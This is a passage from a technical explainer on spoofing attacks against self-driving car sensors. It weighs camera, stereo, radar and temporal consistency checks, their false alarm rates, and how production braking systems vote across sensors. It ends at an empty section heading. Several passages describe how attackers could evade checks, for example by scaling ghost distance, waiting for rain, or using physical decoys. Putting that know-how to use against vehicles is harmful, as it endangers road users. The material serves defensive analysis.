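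An adaptive attacker could avoid this check by keeping the ghost at, say, 1.25 times the real distance from the moment the car comes into view. The box would then grow and shrink as expected. The deception would be smaller but still harmful, because a vehicle trying to keep a 20-meter gap would follow at 16 meters.

### A test of camera-based range

*What Would Trojans Do?*, a later study that Hallyburton also led, tested a defense against an attacker who controls the lidar's output from inside the sensor and moves a real car's points along the line of sight. The defense uses a neural network to estimate each object's 3D position, including its range, from a single camera image. It tracks camera and lidar objects separately and drops those on which the two disagree.

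The researchers compared it with a simpler monitor that keeps a running score for each sensor's support of a track. When a sensor detects the object, its score changes according to how well the measurement fits the track. When the sensor misses the object, the score changes by

ΔL = ln(1 − P_D)

where P_D is the probability that the sensor would detect a real object. If P_D is 0.9, each miss costs 2.3 points. A naive ghost builds up a lidar score while its camera score falls, and the monitor flags the track once the difference is too large. A frustum ghost matches a real camera box, so both scores can rise together.

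The table shows the effect of moving a car's lidar points in this way. A scene counts as unsafe if the attack increased the number of frames in which the vehicle's software calculated a danger that did not exist.

| System | Unsafe scenes, KITTI | Unsafe scenes, nuScenes | Additional missed tracks per frame, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 65% | 67% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary camera-lidar fusion | 60% | 57% | 0.28 |
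| Fusion with the score monitor | 35% | 41% | 0.53 |
| Separate tracks with camera-based range | 0% | 1% | 0.41 |

Camera-based range almost eliminated the false dangers, which is good evidence that the image contains usable information about distance. But the unsafe scenes don't include scenes where the vehicle overlooked a real danger. When the two positions disagree, the defense treats the object as fake and removes it, even if a real car is there. The attack then hides the car instead of moving it, and the vehicle misses more tracks than it does with ordinary fusion.

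The result also comes from only 36 KITTI scenes, so finding no unsafe scenes would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 8%. The attacker used fixed settings and did not try to keep the shift within the camera's range error.

In another attack from the same study, the attacker needs no knowledge of the scene and replays recent lidar scans in reverse order. On a fairly straight road, many of the old objects still line up with the camera boxes. Under this attack, ordinary fusion produced unsafe scenes in 44% of the KITTI recordings, compared with 14% when separate tracks were used, although the paper's introduction gives a rate below 5% for all attacks.

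### Stereo and radar as range checks

A second camera makes the range estimate much more precise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, whose disparity check compares lidar with stereo cameras, report an error of around 9% for one of the best single-camera methods and less than 2% for their stereo method. At 20 meters, those errors are about 1.8 meters and less than 0.4 meters.

Their check counts a pixel as inconsistent if the two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras half a meter apart, a car at 20 meters has a disparity of 18 pixels. A ghost more than 4 meters behind it would exceed the limit. For a car at 40 meters, the ghost would have to be more than 20 meters behind. Lowering the limit to 1 pixel would cut that distance to 5 meters but cause more false alarms.

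Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 KITTI scenes and detected every attack on the lidar alone. But their ghosts were 2.5 meters wide and only 6 to 10 meters away, so they covered a large part of the image. Even without an attack, up to about 20% of the compared pixels disagreed, which would mask the one percentage point that a 200-point ghost adds in the earlier example.

Even calculating the share of wrong points inside each camera box might not be enough, because in the example with 20 false points and 238 real ones, only about 8% of the points in the box would be wrong. A better check would compare the distance the fusion software reports for the car with the stereo distance to the same car. In that example, the software would report about 32 meters and the stereo cameras about 25.

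Hallyburton told the Pratt School of Engineering in 2022 that stereo cameras were likely to be a more reliable check, but that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding when stereo and lidar disagree. Full coverage would also require several pairs of cameras around the vehicle. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack on stereo cameras that shines a different light source into each one, so that the software matches the two lights as one object and calculates a false distance. But to hide a frustum attack, the attacker would have to shift a real car's stereo distance to match the ghost's, which is harder than creating a new obstacle.

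Radar also measures range directly and isn't affected by a laser aimed at the lidar. In the highway attack, radar would still place the car ahead at its true distance and measure a relative speed near zero while the lidar track pulled away. But radar has poor angular resolution, so software might match the ghost to an echo from a car in the next lane. An attacker could also spoof the radar. Neither of Hallyburton's two studies included radar, so they don't provide detection or false alarm rates for this check.

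### Falsifying both sensors

A frustum attack relies on a real car for the camera evidence, but an attacker who falsifies both sensors doesn't need one. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that few of the 48 attack studies in their survey targeted sensor fusion. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, lists 3D-printed objects shaped to evade both camera and lidar detectors, and a later object that attacks radar as well.

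Khan and Hasan proposed a different approach in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026). An infrared projector would draw a pedestrian for the camera while a second device injected matching lidar points at the same place. The attacker would have to estimate the calibration between the two sensors and get both signals into the same fusion cycle, which lasts about 100 milliseconds for a lidar that scans 10 times per second.

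Khan and Hasan edited 400 KITTI scenes instead of building either device. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each image and a matching cluster of points into the scan, 20 to 40 meters ahead. They counted an attack as successful when the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded for 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

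The result doesn't establish that the 342 detections depended on agreement between the sensors. Khan and Hasan used PointPillars, a detector that takes only lidar points by design. They describe a pipeline that attaches image features to the points first, but they report no test with the false points alone. If those points alone would have produced the same detections, the edited images contributed nothing. This is plausible because Hallyburton and colleagues fooled PointPillars without attacking the camera. Separate tests with only the false points, only the edited images, and both in mismatched positions would settle the question.

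Khan and Hasan did not run a consistency check either, and their phantoms may well have failed one. They added false points to each scan without removing the real echoes from behind the phantom. If a phantom car had 200 points and about as many real echoes remained behind it, its laser-penetration ratio would be near 0.5, which a check like CARLO could easily flag. The test also used separate scenes instead of sequences, so it provides no evidence about persistence or motion.

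A physical version of this attack would leave other contradictions. Stereo cameras would measure the projected image as flat, and its proportions would look right from only one position. A vehicle traveling at 13 meters per second moves 1.3 meters between scans, so the attacker would have to keep redrawing the image and moving the lidar points to match. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that these updates are needed and say the next step is a physical test. An attacker inside the vehicle's network could avoid the optical problems by editing the data directly or by freezing both sensors, as described earlier.

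### Real decoys

The simplest way to make the sensors agree is to put an object on the road. An inflatable car blocks laser pulses, casts a lidar shadow, has the right size for its distance and persists from one frame to the next. In road tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, a self-driving vehicle that was not under attack stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable car. Its sensors were working correctly, and a consistency check would have had no inconsistency to detect.

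Cheaper decoys may work too. If an attacker stands a life-size photograph of the back of a van on the road, the camera records a van and the lidar measures an upright surface at the same distance. The flat surface is consistent with a van, since many have flat backs. The radar signal is harder to fake because cardboard and thin plastic reflect radio waves weakly, but an attacker could add metal foil. Manufacturers already design soft target cars, which carmakers use to test automatic braking, to resemble real cars on both camera and radar.

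A decoy requires no precise timing or knowledge of the vehicle's software, but the attacker has to place it on the road and can't switch it off. It will probably stop human drivers too. Other evidence can sometimes identify a decoy. For example, a thermal camera might show that a mannequin is as cold as the road. But a vehicle approaching a car-shaped object usually can't determine whether it is made of foam or steel, and braking is the right response until it can.

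## How often do honest sensors disagree?

Working sensors often contradict each other, so a consistency check may raise an alarm when nobody is attacking. The check also misses a solid decoy, because the decoy causes no contradiction between sensors.

### Why working sensors contradict each other

The sensors are mounted in different places, so one may have a clear view of an object that is partly hidden from another. Suppose a lidar is on the roof, 1.8 meters above the road, and a camera is behind the windshield at 1.3 meters. A car 1.5 meters tall is parked 10 meters ahead, and a pedestrian 1.7 meters tall is standing 5 meters behind it. The lidar's pulses pass over the parked car and hit the pedestrian above 1.35 meters, on the head and shoulders. The camera records only the part of the pedestrian above 1.6 meters, which is the top 10 centimeters of the head. The lidar software may detect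 the pedestrian, but the camera software probably won't.

Timing causes further mismatches. Shahriar and colleagues note that cameras typically record 30 to 60 images per second and lidars 10 to 20 scans. An image and a scan therefore rarely coincide. At 30 images per second, the nearest image is at most 17 milliseconds from the scan, and a car crossing the road at 15 meters per second moves only 25 centimeters in that time. But if a busy computer delays a scan by a tenth of a second and doesn't correct for the delay, the car moves 1.5 meters. For a car 4.5 meters long, the overlap between the camera and lidar boxes falls to 0.5.

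A bumpy road can also throw off calibration by turning the camera or shifting the lidar in its mount. Flying gravel can crack a lens, and another car's high beams can swamp the lidar's detectors. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) model 16 kinds of camera fault, as well as faults in lidar, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They injected such faults into Baidu's Apollo software in simulation, and more than 60% of the safety violations they found also occurred in tests with a real vehicle. An alarm about a faulty sensor can therefore be worth having even if there is no attacker.

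*MambaFusion* (2026) lists heat, vibration and stress on the mounts as causes of drift, and treats a rotation of 0.5° as realistic. That much drift reduced its fusion detector's performance by only 3.3%, even without a module designed to correct for it. Box matching is more sensitive, because at 40 meters a sideways rotation of 0.5° shifts a lidar box by 35 centimeters. The overlap is then 0.68 for a car 1.8 meters wide but only 0.18 for a pedestrian half a meter wide. A check that required an overlap of 0.3 would accept the car and flag the pedestrian.

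Combining sensors can also give worse results than using one alone. In tests on real data with imperfect calibration, *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) found that a standard camera-lidar detector scored 0.573 and a lidar-only detector scored 0.742. The camera-lidar detector's estimates of which way objects were facing were close to random.

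Many other contradictions come from the scene itself or from the detection software:

| Cause | Example | Resulting contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | A wet road reflects laser pulses away from the vehicle | The lidar records a gap where the image shows road |
| Fog | A car ahead fades from the image, but its license plate still reflects the laser | Only the lidar detects the car |
| Spray | A truck's wheels throw up a cloud of droplets | The lidar records a cluster of points where the image shows haze |
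| Steam | Steam rises from a manhole | The lidar detects an obstacle where the image shows a thin cloud |
| Glass and mirrors | A shop window reflects a pedestrian | The camera detects a person where the lidar measures the shop's interior |
| Darkness | A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses at night | Only the lidar detects the pedestrian |
| Dark paint | A black car absorbs most of the laser light | Only the camera detects the car |
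| Distance | A traffic cone far ahead returns one or two lidar points | Only the camera detects the cone |
| Posters | A bus carries a life-size photograph of a person | The camera detects a person where the lidar measures the side of a bus |
| Detector error | Lidar software labels a flower bed as a vehicle | The image shows no vehicle there |

The flower bed is a real example from Sun and colleagues. Their free-space check, CARLO, removed some errors of this kind, and the average precision of PointPillars on moderately difficult cars rose from 76.9% to 78.6%. An alarm can therefore correctly flag a misidentified object even when there is no attacker, but it is still a false alarm for an attack detector.

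Developers can't eliminate false detections just by ignoring those with low confidence. *VaLID* (2024) found that a lidar detector made false detections at every level of confidence on the KITTI dataset. It also found that camera detectors missed some objects and detected others that the lidar detector had missed.

### How often camera and lidar detections fail to match

The best measurements come from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes validation data, which contained no attacks, and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labeled objects. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the lidar's correct detections that had no matching camera detection.

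| Objects | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Lidar detections without a camera match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 37% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 27% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 34% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 42% |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 46% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 32% |
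| 0–10 m away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 16% |
| 10–30 m away | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 33% |
| 30–50 m away | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 47% |
| Over 50 m away | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 50% |

A check that treated every unmatched lidar detection as a ghost would reject more than a third of the real objects the lidar had found. Even within 10 meters, it would reject about one in six. The data contain about 31 labeled objects per frame in all directions, so nearly 10 real objects in an average frame were found by only one of the two sensors.

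These rates depend on a strict matching rule. Cao and colleagues compared boxes on a map of the road and required an overlap of at least 0.3 with the labeled box. If a camera detector places a 4-meter car more than about 2.2 meters too far away, the overlap falls below 0.3 and the detection counts as a miss. At 40 meters, that is an error of only about 5%. A check that compares boxes in the image would ignore this error in distance, so it should find fewer mismatches.

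Cao and colleagues counted only missed objects, however, so the figures leave out alarms caused by false detections. A false detection by one sensor usually has no match from another sensor either.

Small objects were the most likely to be detected only by the camera. The share of objects that only the camera detected was highest between 10 and 30 meters, where the lidar points had thinned out but the image was still sharp enough. The lidar found 7 percentage points more objects than the camera in front of the vehicle, but 20 points more behind it. The paper suggests this is because the rear camera has a wider lens, which spreads its pixels over a larger area.

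In two other datasets, the share of camera-only detections was also higher for pedestrians than for cars. The camera was the only sensor to detect 14.8% of pedestrians and 5.1% of cars in Waymo's data, and 11.2% of pedestrians and 3.8% of cars in KITTI. The rates depend on the detectors. When Cao and colleagues replaced the best camera detector with an older one, the camera-only share for pedestrians in nuScenes fell from 13.7% to 6.4%, because the older detector found fewer pedestrians overall.

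### What rain does to the checks

Cao and colleagues didn't measure the effect of weather. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, examined what rain does to lidar and to the checks that depend on it. They model the strength of an echo as

P = (ρ / z²) · exp(−2 · 0.01 · R^0.6 · z)

where ρ is how well the object reflects the laser, z is its distance in meters and R is the rain rate in millimeters per hour. At 20 meters, rain of 5 millimeters per hour leaves about 35% of the power that would return through dry air, and 30 millimeters per hour leaves about 5%.

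A thin film of water on the road also acts like a mirror. In heavy rain, the number of ground points more than 12 meters away fell by over 90%, leaving holes that look like lidar shadows.

CARLO counts the echoes from behind an object, but a wet road returns few. For ghosts 10 or more meters away, at most about 10% of the points in the frustum were behind the ghost. That share is normal for a real car, so CARLO would accept these ghosts. Shadow-Catcher also accepted ghosts, because the empty road behind them resembled a real shadow. For both detectors, the main effect of rain is missed attacks.

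False alarms are a greater risk for the method that searches for hidden objects by their shadows, because it starts from empty ground, which is common on a wet road. Capraru and colleagues found that the method labeled ghosts as hidden objects.

Checks over time, such as 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, need an object to return a fairly steady number of points. At 13 meters, the number of points from a car varied between about 50 and 100 as the rain rate changed from 40 to 10 millimeters per hour. Rain can intensify from 2 to 12 millimeters per hour in less than 30 seconds. With a low alarm threshold, a real object that fades and returns may look like a ghost that suddenly appeared, but a threshold high enough to allow for this can let actual ghosts through.

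The paper gives no false positive rates for these checks in rain, but its simulation shows how rain could make camera and lidar disagree. With a 16-channel lidar, PointPillars detected a real car 20 to 24 meters away every time in clear weather but only 20% of the time in heavy rain, when a camera might still detect it. The lidar received 37 to 46 points from the car in clear weather and 0 to 19 in heavy rain. With a 64-channel lidar, the detection rate stayed at 100%. These percentages are rough because the simulation placed the car at only five distances in that range.

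The authors expect fog, snow and dust to weaken the checks too, but they did not test these conditions. Fog absorbs and scatters more light than rain at the same visibility, snowflakes create stray points, and dust makes the echoes from the ground patchy.

### From a percentage to alarms per hour

A car that checks 10 objects per frame at 10 frames per second makes 360,000 checks per hour. A false positive rate of 5% per check would produce 18,000 false positives per hour. Limiting false positives to one per 1,000 hours would require a rate of about 3 per billion checks.

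Whether errors are independent doesn't affect the average number of flags, but it does affect the number of separate incidents. The target of 3 in a billion assumes that each false flag is independent and raises a separate alarm. If false flags instead came in runs of 20 successive frames, for example because of an overhanging branch, and the vehicle treated each run as one alarm, a rate 20 times as high would be acceptable. Real errors fall somewhere between these cases, and published tests rarely report how long a false alarm lasts.

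False positive rates per track or per scene can't be used in this calculation unchanged. If 10 objects are always in view and each stays for 5 seconds, the vehicle encounters 7,200 objects per hour, and a false positive rate of 5% per track produces 360 false alarms. Multiplying 5% by 360,000 would give 18,000, which is 50 times too high.

Confusing rates per frame with rates per object causes a similar error. If a frame contains 20 vehicles and errors are independent, an error rate of about 3% per vehicle would produce the 47.2% per frame that Cho and colleagues measured for CARLO.

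CARLO's original test reported precision, the share of flags that were correct, instead of a false positive rate. If each frame contained one ghost that the detector had reported, and CARLO caught 95% of these ghosts, a precision of 99.5% would mean about one false flag every 210 frames, or roughly 170 per hour at 10 frames per second.

The table converts the main published results to the same driving conditions. The last column assumes 10 objects in view, 10 frames per second and 5 seconds per object. Clips are treated as tracks, and AION makes one check per frame.

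| Check | False positive rate | True positive rate | Dataset | Source of boxes | False flags per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple camera-lidar matching, from Cao and colleagues | 37% per real object the lidar detects | Not tested | nuScenes | Camera and lidar detectors | 134,000 |
| CARLO, from Sun and colleagues | About 0.5% per frame, calculated from precision | About 95% | KITTI | Lidar detectors | 170 |
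| CARLO, retested by Cho and colleagues | 47–48% per frame | 48–54% | nuScenes | Lidar detector | 17,000 |
| Shadow-Catcher, from Hau and colleagues | 6.9% per object | 94% | KITTI | Human labels | 25,000 |
| Shadow-Catcher, retested by Hallyburton and colleagues | 64–97% per object | 9–42% of frustum attacks | KITTI | Five detectors | 230,000–350,000 |
| 3D-TC2, retested by Cho and colleagues | 16–21% per frame | 46–99% | nuScenes | Two lidar detectors | 5,900–7,500 |
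| ADoPT, from Cho and colleagues | 4.5–9.3% per frame | 85–98% | nuScenes | None needed | 1,600–3,300 |
| PercepGuard, from Man and colleagues | 5% per track | 42–100% | BDD100K | Camera detector | 360 |
| PhySense, from Yu and colleagues | 5.1% per clip | 99.7% | nuScenes | Camera detector | 370 |
| AION, from Shahriar and colleagues | Under 1% per window | 29–49% of lidar delays | nuScenes | None needed | Under 360 |

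These are estimates for comparison, not predictions for a particular car. The table isn't a ranking, because the checks look for different attacks. The hourly figures for PercepGuard and PhySense are low partly because each is assumed to make one decision per object. Either could raise many more flags if it made a new decision in every frame.

CARLO's two results differ by a factor of about 100. The datasets used different lidars, and the original result counted false flags only indirectly. Shadow-Catcher's results differ partly because the boxes came from different sources.

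Hau and colleagues consider Shadow-Catcher's false alarms fairly harmless because the check still accepts the larger object behind the flagged one, so the vehicle still registers an obstacle. This is reasonable if the two objects are almost touching. But if a pedestrian is 3 meters in front of a parked van, a vehicle that stops just short of the van will hit the pedestrian.

All the hourly figures are far above one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and the usual datasets are too small to show that a check meets that target. If false alarms are independent, a carmaker would need about 3,000 hours of driving without one to be 95% confident that the check meets it. The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 5.6 hours in total.

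### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even a check that met the target would mostly raise false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is caused by an attack:

P(attack | alarm) = T · A / (T · A + F · (1 − A))

Suppose one driving hour in 100,000 includes an attack, and the check raises an alarm in 95% of those hours and in one of every 1,000 hours without an attack. About 0.9% of alarms would then be real, with about 105 false alarms for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to be as rare as detected attacks, about one per 105,000 hours.

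The attack rate in this example is an assumption, and attacks could be more common in some places than others. By the same rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, whatever the initial rate. For Shadow-Catcher, that is 0.94 / 0.069, or about 14. If the odds that a detected object was fake were one in a million before the alarm, they are about 14 in a million after it.

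A second check could multiply the odds again only if its errors had different causes from the first check's. A wet road can cause errors in both a penetration check and a shadow check, so their agreement adds little evidence in the rain.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* sets its threshold from attack-free data. The developer chooses a false alarm rate, such as 1%, and sets the threshold so that only that share of normal disparity errors exceeds it.

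Even a good check can miss most attacks if its false positive rate has to be very low. Suppose a check's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for real objects and 4 for fake ones. Its AUROC would be 0.998, well above AION's 0.95. It would catch 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, but only about 3% at a rate of 3 in a billion.

Thresholds that depend on range can avoid some of this loss. In tests by Cao and colleagues, both detectors found 89% of the cars that were less than 30 meters away and returned at least 50 lidar points. A check limited to such cars would still encounter mismatches, but it wouldn't reject a distant pedestrian for returning too few points. An attacker could evade this check by placing a ghost farther away or using fewer than 50 points. A separate check would then be needed to flag nearby cars that return too few points.

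Capraru and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds as the weather changes. They found that shadow and penetration checks failed at about 10 meters and beyond on wet roads, regardless of the rain rate, so a vehicle would lose little by ignoring those checks at those distances on wet roads. But an attacker could wait for rain, and in the team's simulations 20 well-placed points were enough to create a ghost car.

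Calibration monitoring removes one cause of false alarms without raising the threshold. But a monitor that only compares the camera with the lidar can't identify which one has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) shows that turning the lidar by 3° or the camera by 3° in the opposite direction produces the same misalignment between them, but the lidar error harms object detection much more. FlowCalib therefore checks the lidar's angle relative to the vehicle, using the apparent motion of the lidar points as the vehicle drives.

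Software that corrects calibration automatically would leave errors that the calibration has absorbed, like those in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*. It could also mistake an attacker's steady shift for drift and adjust to it. If the cross-check instead allows for up to 0.5° of drift, an attacker can move an object 35 centimeters sideways at 40 meters without raising an alarm.

 

In the 2024 paper, one network finds each object in both the image and the point cloud and gives the two detections the same identity, so the software doesn't have to project boxes from one sensor to the other. On a dataset with imprecise calibration, projected boxes were much less accurate. But a network that pairs detections despite misalignment might also pair a slightly misplaced ghost with a real car.

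Requiring several flagged frames in a row helps most when errors are brief and unrelated. If a check wrongly flags 5% of objects in each frame and its errors are independent, requiring seven frames in a row (0.7 seconds) brings the chance of a false alarm below 3 in a billion. But a check that catches 95% of attacked frames would then catch only 70% of attacks lasting exactly seven frames. If a false flag has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, as in the earlier example of lasting errors, meeting the same target requires 76 frames, or 7.6 seconds. A car moving at 25 meters per second travels 190 meters in that time.

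## How do production cars make radar and camera confirm each other?

Carmakers had to deal with false alarms long before researchers proposed consistency checks against attackers. A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a collision seems imminent, and braking for every sensor error would be dangerous. Many carmakers therefore fit both a radar and a camera, and set a rule for how many sensors must detect an obstacle before the car brakes.

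### What each rule costs

Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and mistakes 1% of harmless objects, such as bridges, for obstacles. Suppose also that the errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, false braking takes two errors at once, but a miss by either sensor prevents braking:

missed obstacles = m₁ + m₂ − m₁ · m₂ = 1.99%  
false braking = f₁ · f₂ = 0.01%

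If one detection is enough, the two figures swap. Adding a third sensor, such as a lidar, allows a majority vote, which goes wrong only when at least two sensors do. If all three have the same error rate p, the rate for the vote is

3p² − 2p³ = 0.03%

| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | False braking | What an attacker can do by deceiving one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1% | 1% | Hide an object or create a ghost |
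| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | Hide an object |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | Create a ghost |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | Create a ghost |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | Neither, unless another sensor also errs |

If an attacker blinds the lidar, the camera and radar must both detect an obstacle for the vote to register it, and the miss rate rises from 0.03% to 1.99%.

BMW uses a vote of this kind in its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain that the car normally follows a plan based on all its sensors together. Separately, the camera, lidar and radar channels each calculate safety limits, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. If the car violates the limits of at least two channels, it switches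 to a safe fallback path.

Werling and colleagues also show why engineers like such votes. In their illustrative example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Because a sensor with no misses so far could still fail, they estimate the miss rates as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote would miss about 1 pedestrian in 91,000. Proving that by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 faultless stops, 100 times the number of encounters used to test the sensors.

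### When errors coincide

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, relaxes that assumption with a factor c:

P(both sensors err) ≤ c · p₁ · p₂

If errors are independent, c is 1. A two-of-three vote then misses at most 3cp² of dangerous situations, and the chance of either a miss or a false alarm is at most 6cp².

Suppose that whenever one sensor misses an obstacle, each of the others has a 30% chance of missing it too. With p at 1%, c is 30. A car that brakes when either of two sensors detects something then misses 0.3% of obstacles instead of 0.01%. The two-of-three vote is guaranteed to miss no more than 0.9%, which is hardly better than a single sensor. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect something misses slightly fewer obstacles than before, 1.7%, because the misses overlap. But if false alarms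 coincide just as often, its rate of false braking rises thirtyfold, to 0.3%.

The Mobileye paper sets a target of less than one dangerous sensing error per billion hours. If the sensor systems' errors are independent, the formula allows each system one dangerous miss and one dangerous false alarm per 77,000 hours. If c were 100, meaning that two systems could err together 100 times as often as independent systems would, each system would have to be ten times as reliable.

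The paper argues that c should be small because the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect false ones. This is plausible but hard to confirm by driving. At one error per 77,000 hours, showing with 95% confidence that c is below 100 would take about 180 million hours without a joint error. An attacker who spoofs two sensors together makes their errors coincide, so a value of c measured in normal traffic does not apply to such an attack.

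### Why radar struggles with stationary objects

From a moving car, everything that stands still appears to approach. *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this to separate stationary objects from moving ones. For a radar moving at speed v, a stationary object at an angle θ from the direction of travel approaches at

v_r = v · cos θ

An echo that doesn't fit the formula comes from a moving object, but the formula can't distinguish a stopped car from a bridge. When the car carrying the radar drives at 30 meters per second, a stopped car straight ahead approaches at 30 meters per second. A bridge 100 meters away and 4.5 meters above the radar is at an angle of 2.6°, so it approaches at 29.97 meters per second. The difference is too small for a typical automotive radar to measure.

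Height would distinguish them, but older radars measure it poorly or not at all. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019) lists a method that compares an object's direct echo with its reflection off the road surface and averages the results as the car approaches. Roads that rise or dip make this harder, because a bridge can be straight ahead of the radar until the car is nearly under it.

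Radar can also raise false alarms when its signals bounce off guard rails or concrete barriers and return by an indirect path. These false detections can last several time steps (*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, 2021), so waiting for a few more frames doesn't remove them.

Older systems gave little weight to radar echoes from objects that the radar had not detected moving. This prevented most braking for bridges and signs, but the systems also discounted cars that were already stopped when they came into view. A car that the radar had tracked before it stopped was easier to keep treating as an obstacle, because its earlier motion showed that it was a vehicle.

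Alternatively, a car can use its camera to confirm such echoes. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a prototype in which the radar finds a target and the camera software examines only that part of the image. The car braked in all 33 staged emergencies, though a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to 9%. It also braked in all three sessions without a threat. The researchers had set a low threshold for confirmation to avoid misses, and they expect a higher one to reduce false braking but cause some misses. The camera can't add a target that the radar missed, so an attacker could defeat this design by hiding an object from the radar alone.

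### Tesla's move away from radar

Tesla has changed its rule for combining radar and camera more than once. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) neither warned nor braked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated. Its *ODI Resume* (2017) explains that braking required radar and camera to agree. The camera software recognized vehicles by comparing them with images of vehicles from behind, and the radar looked for vehicles traveling in the same direction as the car. The side of a crossing trailer fit neither description.

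Letting the car brake when either sensor alone detected an obstacle might not have saved the driver, because both sensors had the same blind spot, which engineers had built in, partly to avoid false braking. NHTSA found no defect, and none of the manufacturers and suppliers it surveyed had designed automatic emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016.

That September, Tesla announced that radar would be able to trigger braking without the camera. According to the company's explanation, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, the main difficulty was false alarms, because the hollow bottom of a soda can reflects radar strongly enough to look like a large obstacle. Tesla planned to compare radar snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart and to build a shared list of harmless objects. Cars would record where radar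 alone would have made them brake, and Tesla would add an object to the list if several drivers passed it safely. Braking would start gently and reach full force only when the software was about 99.99% certain of a collision.

Such a list works for bridges because they stay in one place. But a car stopped under a listed bridge returns an echo from nearly the same position, and the software still has to distinguish the two.

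In May 2021, Tesla announced that it would remove radar from Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, explained why in a talk covered in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* (Yoney, 2021). He quoted a tweet by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Karpathy said the cameras had improved so much that the radar added little, and that manhole covers and overpasses caused false radar readings.

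IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that Karpathy said the camera-only system clearly outperformed the old one. In an example from *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk, the old system detected a stationary vehicle at 110 meters, while the new one began slowing at 180. At 30 meters per second, stopping in 110 meters takes a deceleration of 4.1 meters per second squared, compared with 2.5 for 180 meters. The notes also give a crash rate of one per 5 million miles for the old system, but the new one had covered only 1.7 million miles on Autopilot. The old rate would predict 0.34 crashes over that distance, so the comparison is weak evidence.

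The answer to Musk's question depends on how the sensors disagree. If both detect the same car but measure different distances, software can average the two, giving more weight to the more precise sensor, and get a result more precise than either measurement. Averaging doesn't help when the radar detects an obstacle and the camera records an empty road. The software then has to judge which sensor is more likely to be wrong. Near a bridge, it's probably the radar, but in fog the camera may well have missed something.

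In private messages from 2021, published in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), Musk wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed. By 2025 he was arguing more broadly that lidar and radar reduce safety because their data can conflict with the camera's.

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarizes a 2023 Washington Post report, based on anonymous former employees, that Musk had overruled engineers who opposed removing radar. According to Just Auto, the newspaper interviewed nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, who described a rise in crashes and near misses. Carscoops cites the newspaper's count of 107 complaints of sudden unexplained braking in three months, compared with 34 in the previous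 22 months. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, said the missing radar was a big part of the problem but not the only cause.

The complaint figures can't show how much more often the cars braked. They don't account for the number of cars on the road or the miles driven, and publicity affects how many owners complain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that owners filed hundreds of complaints in one month after a newspaper article about the problem.

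### What the federal investigation found

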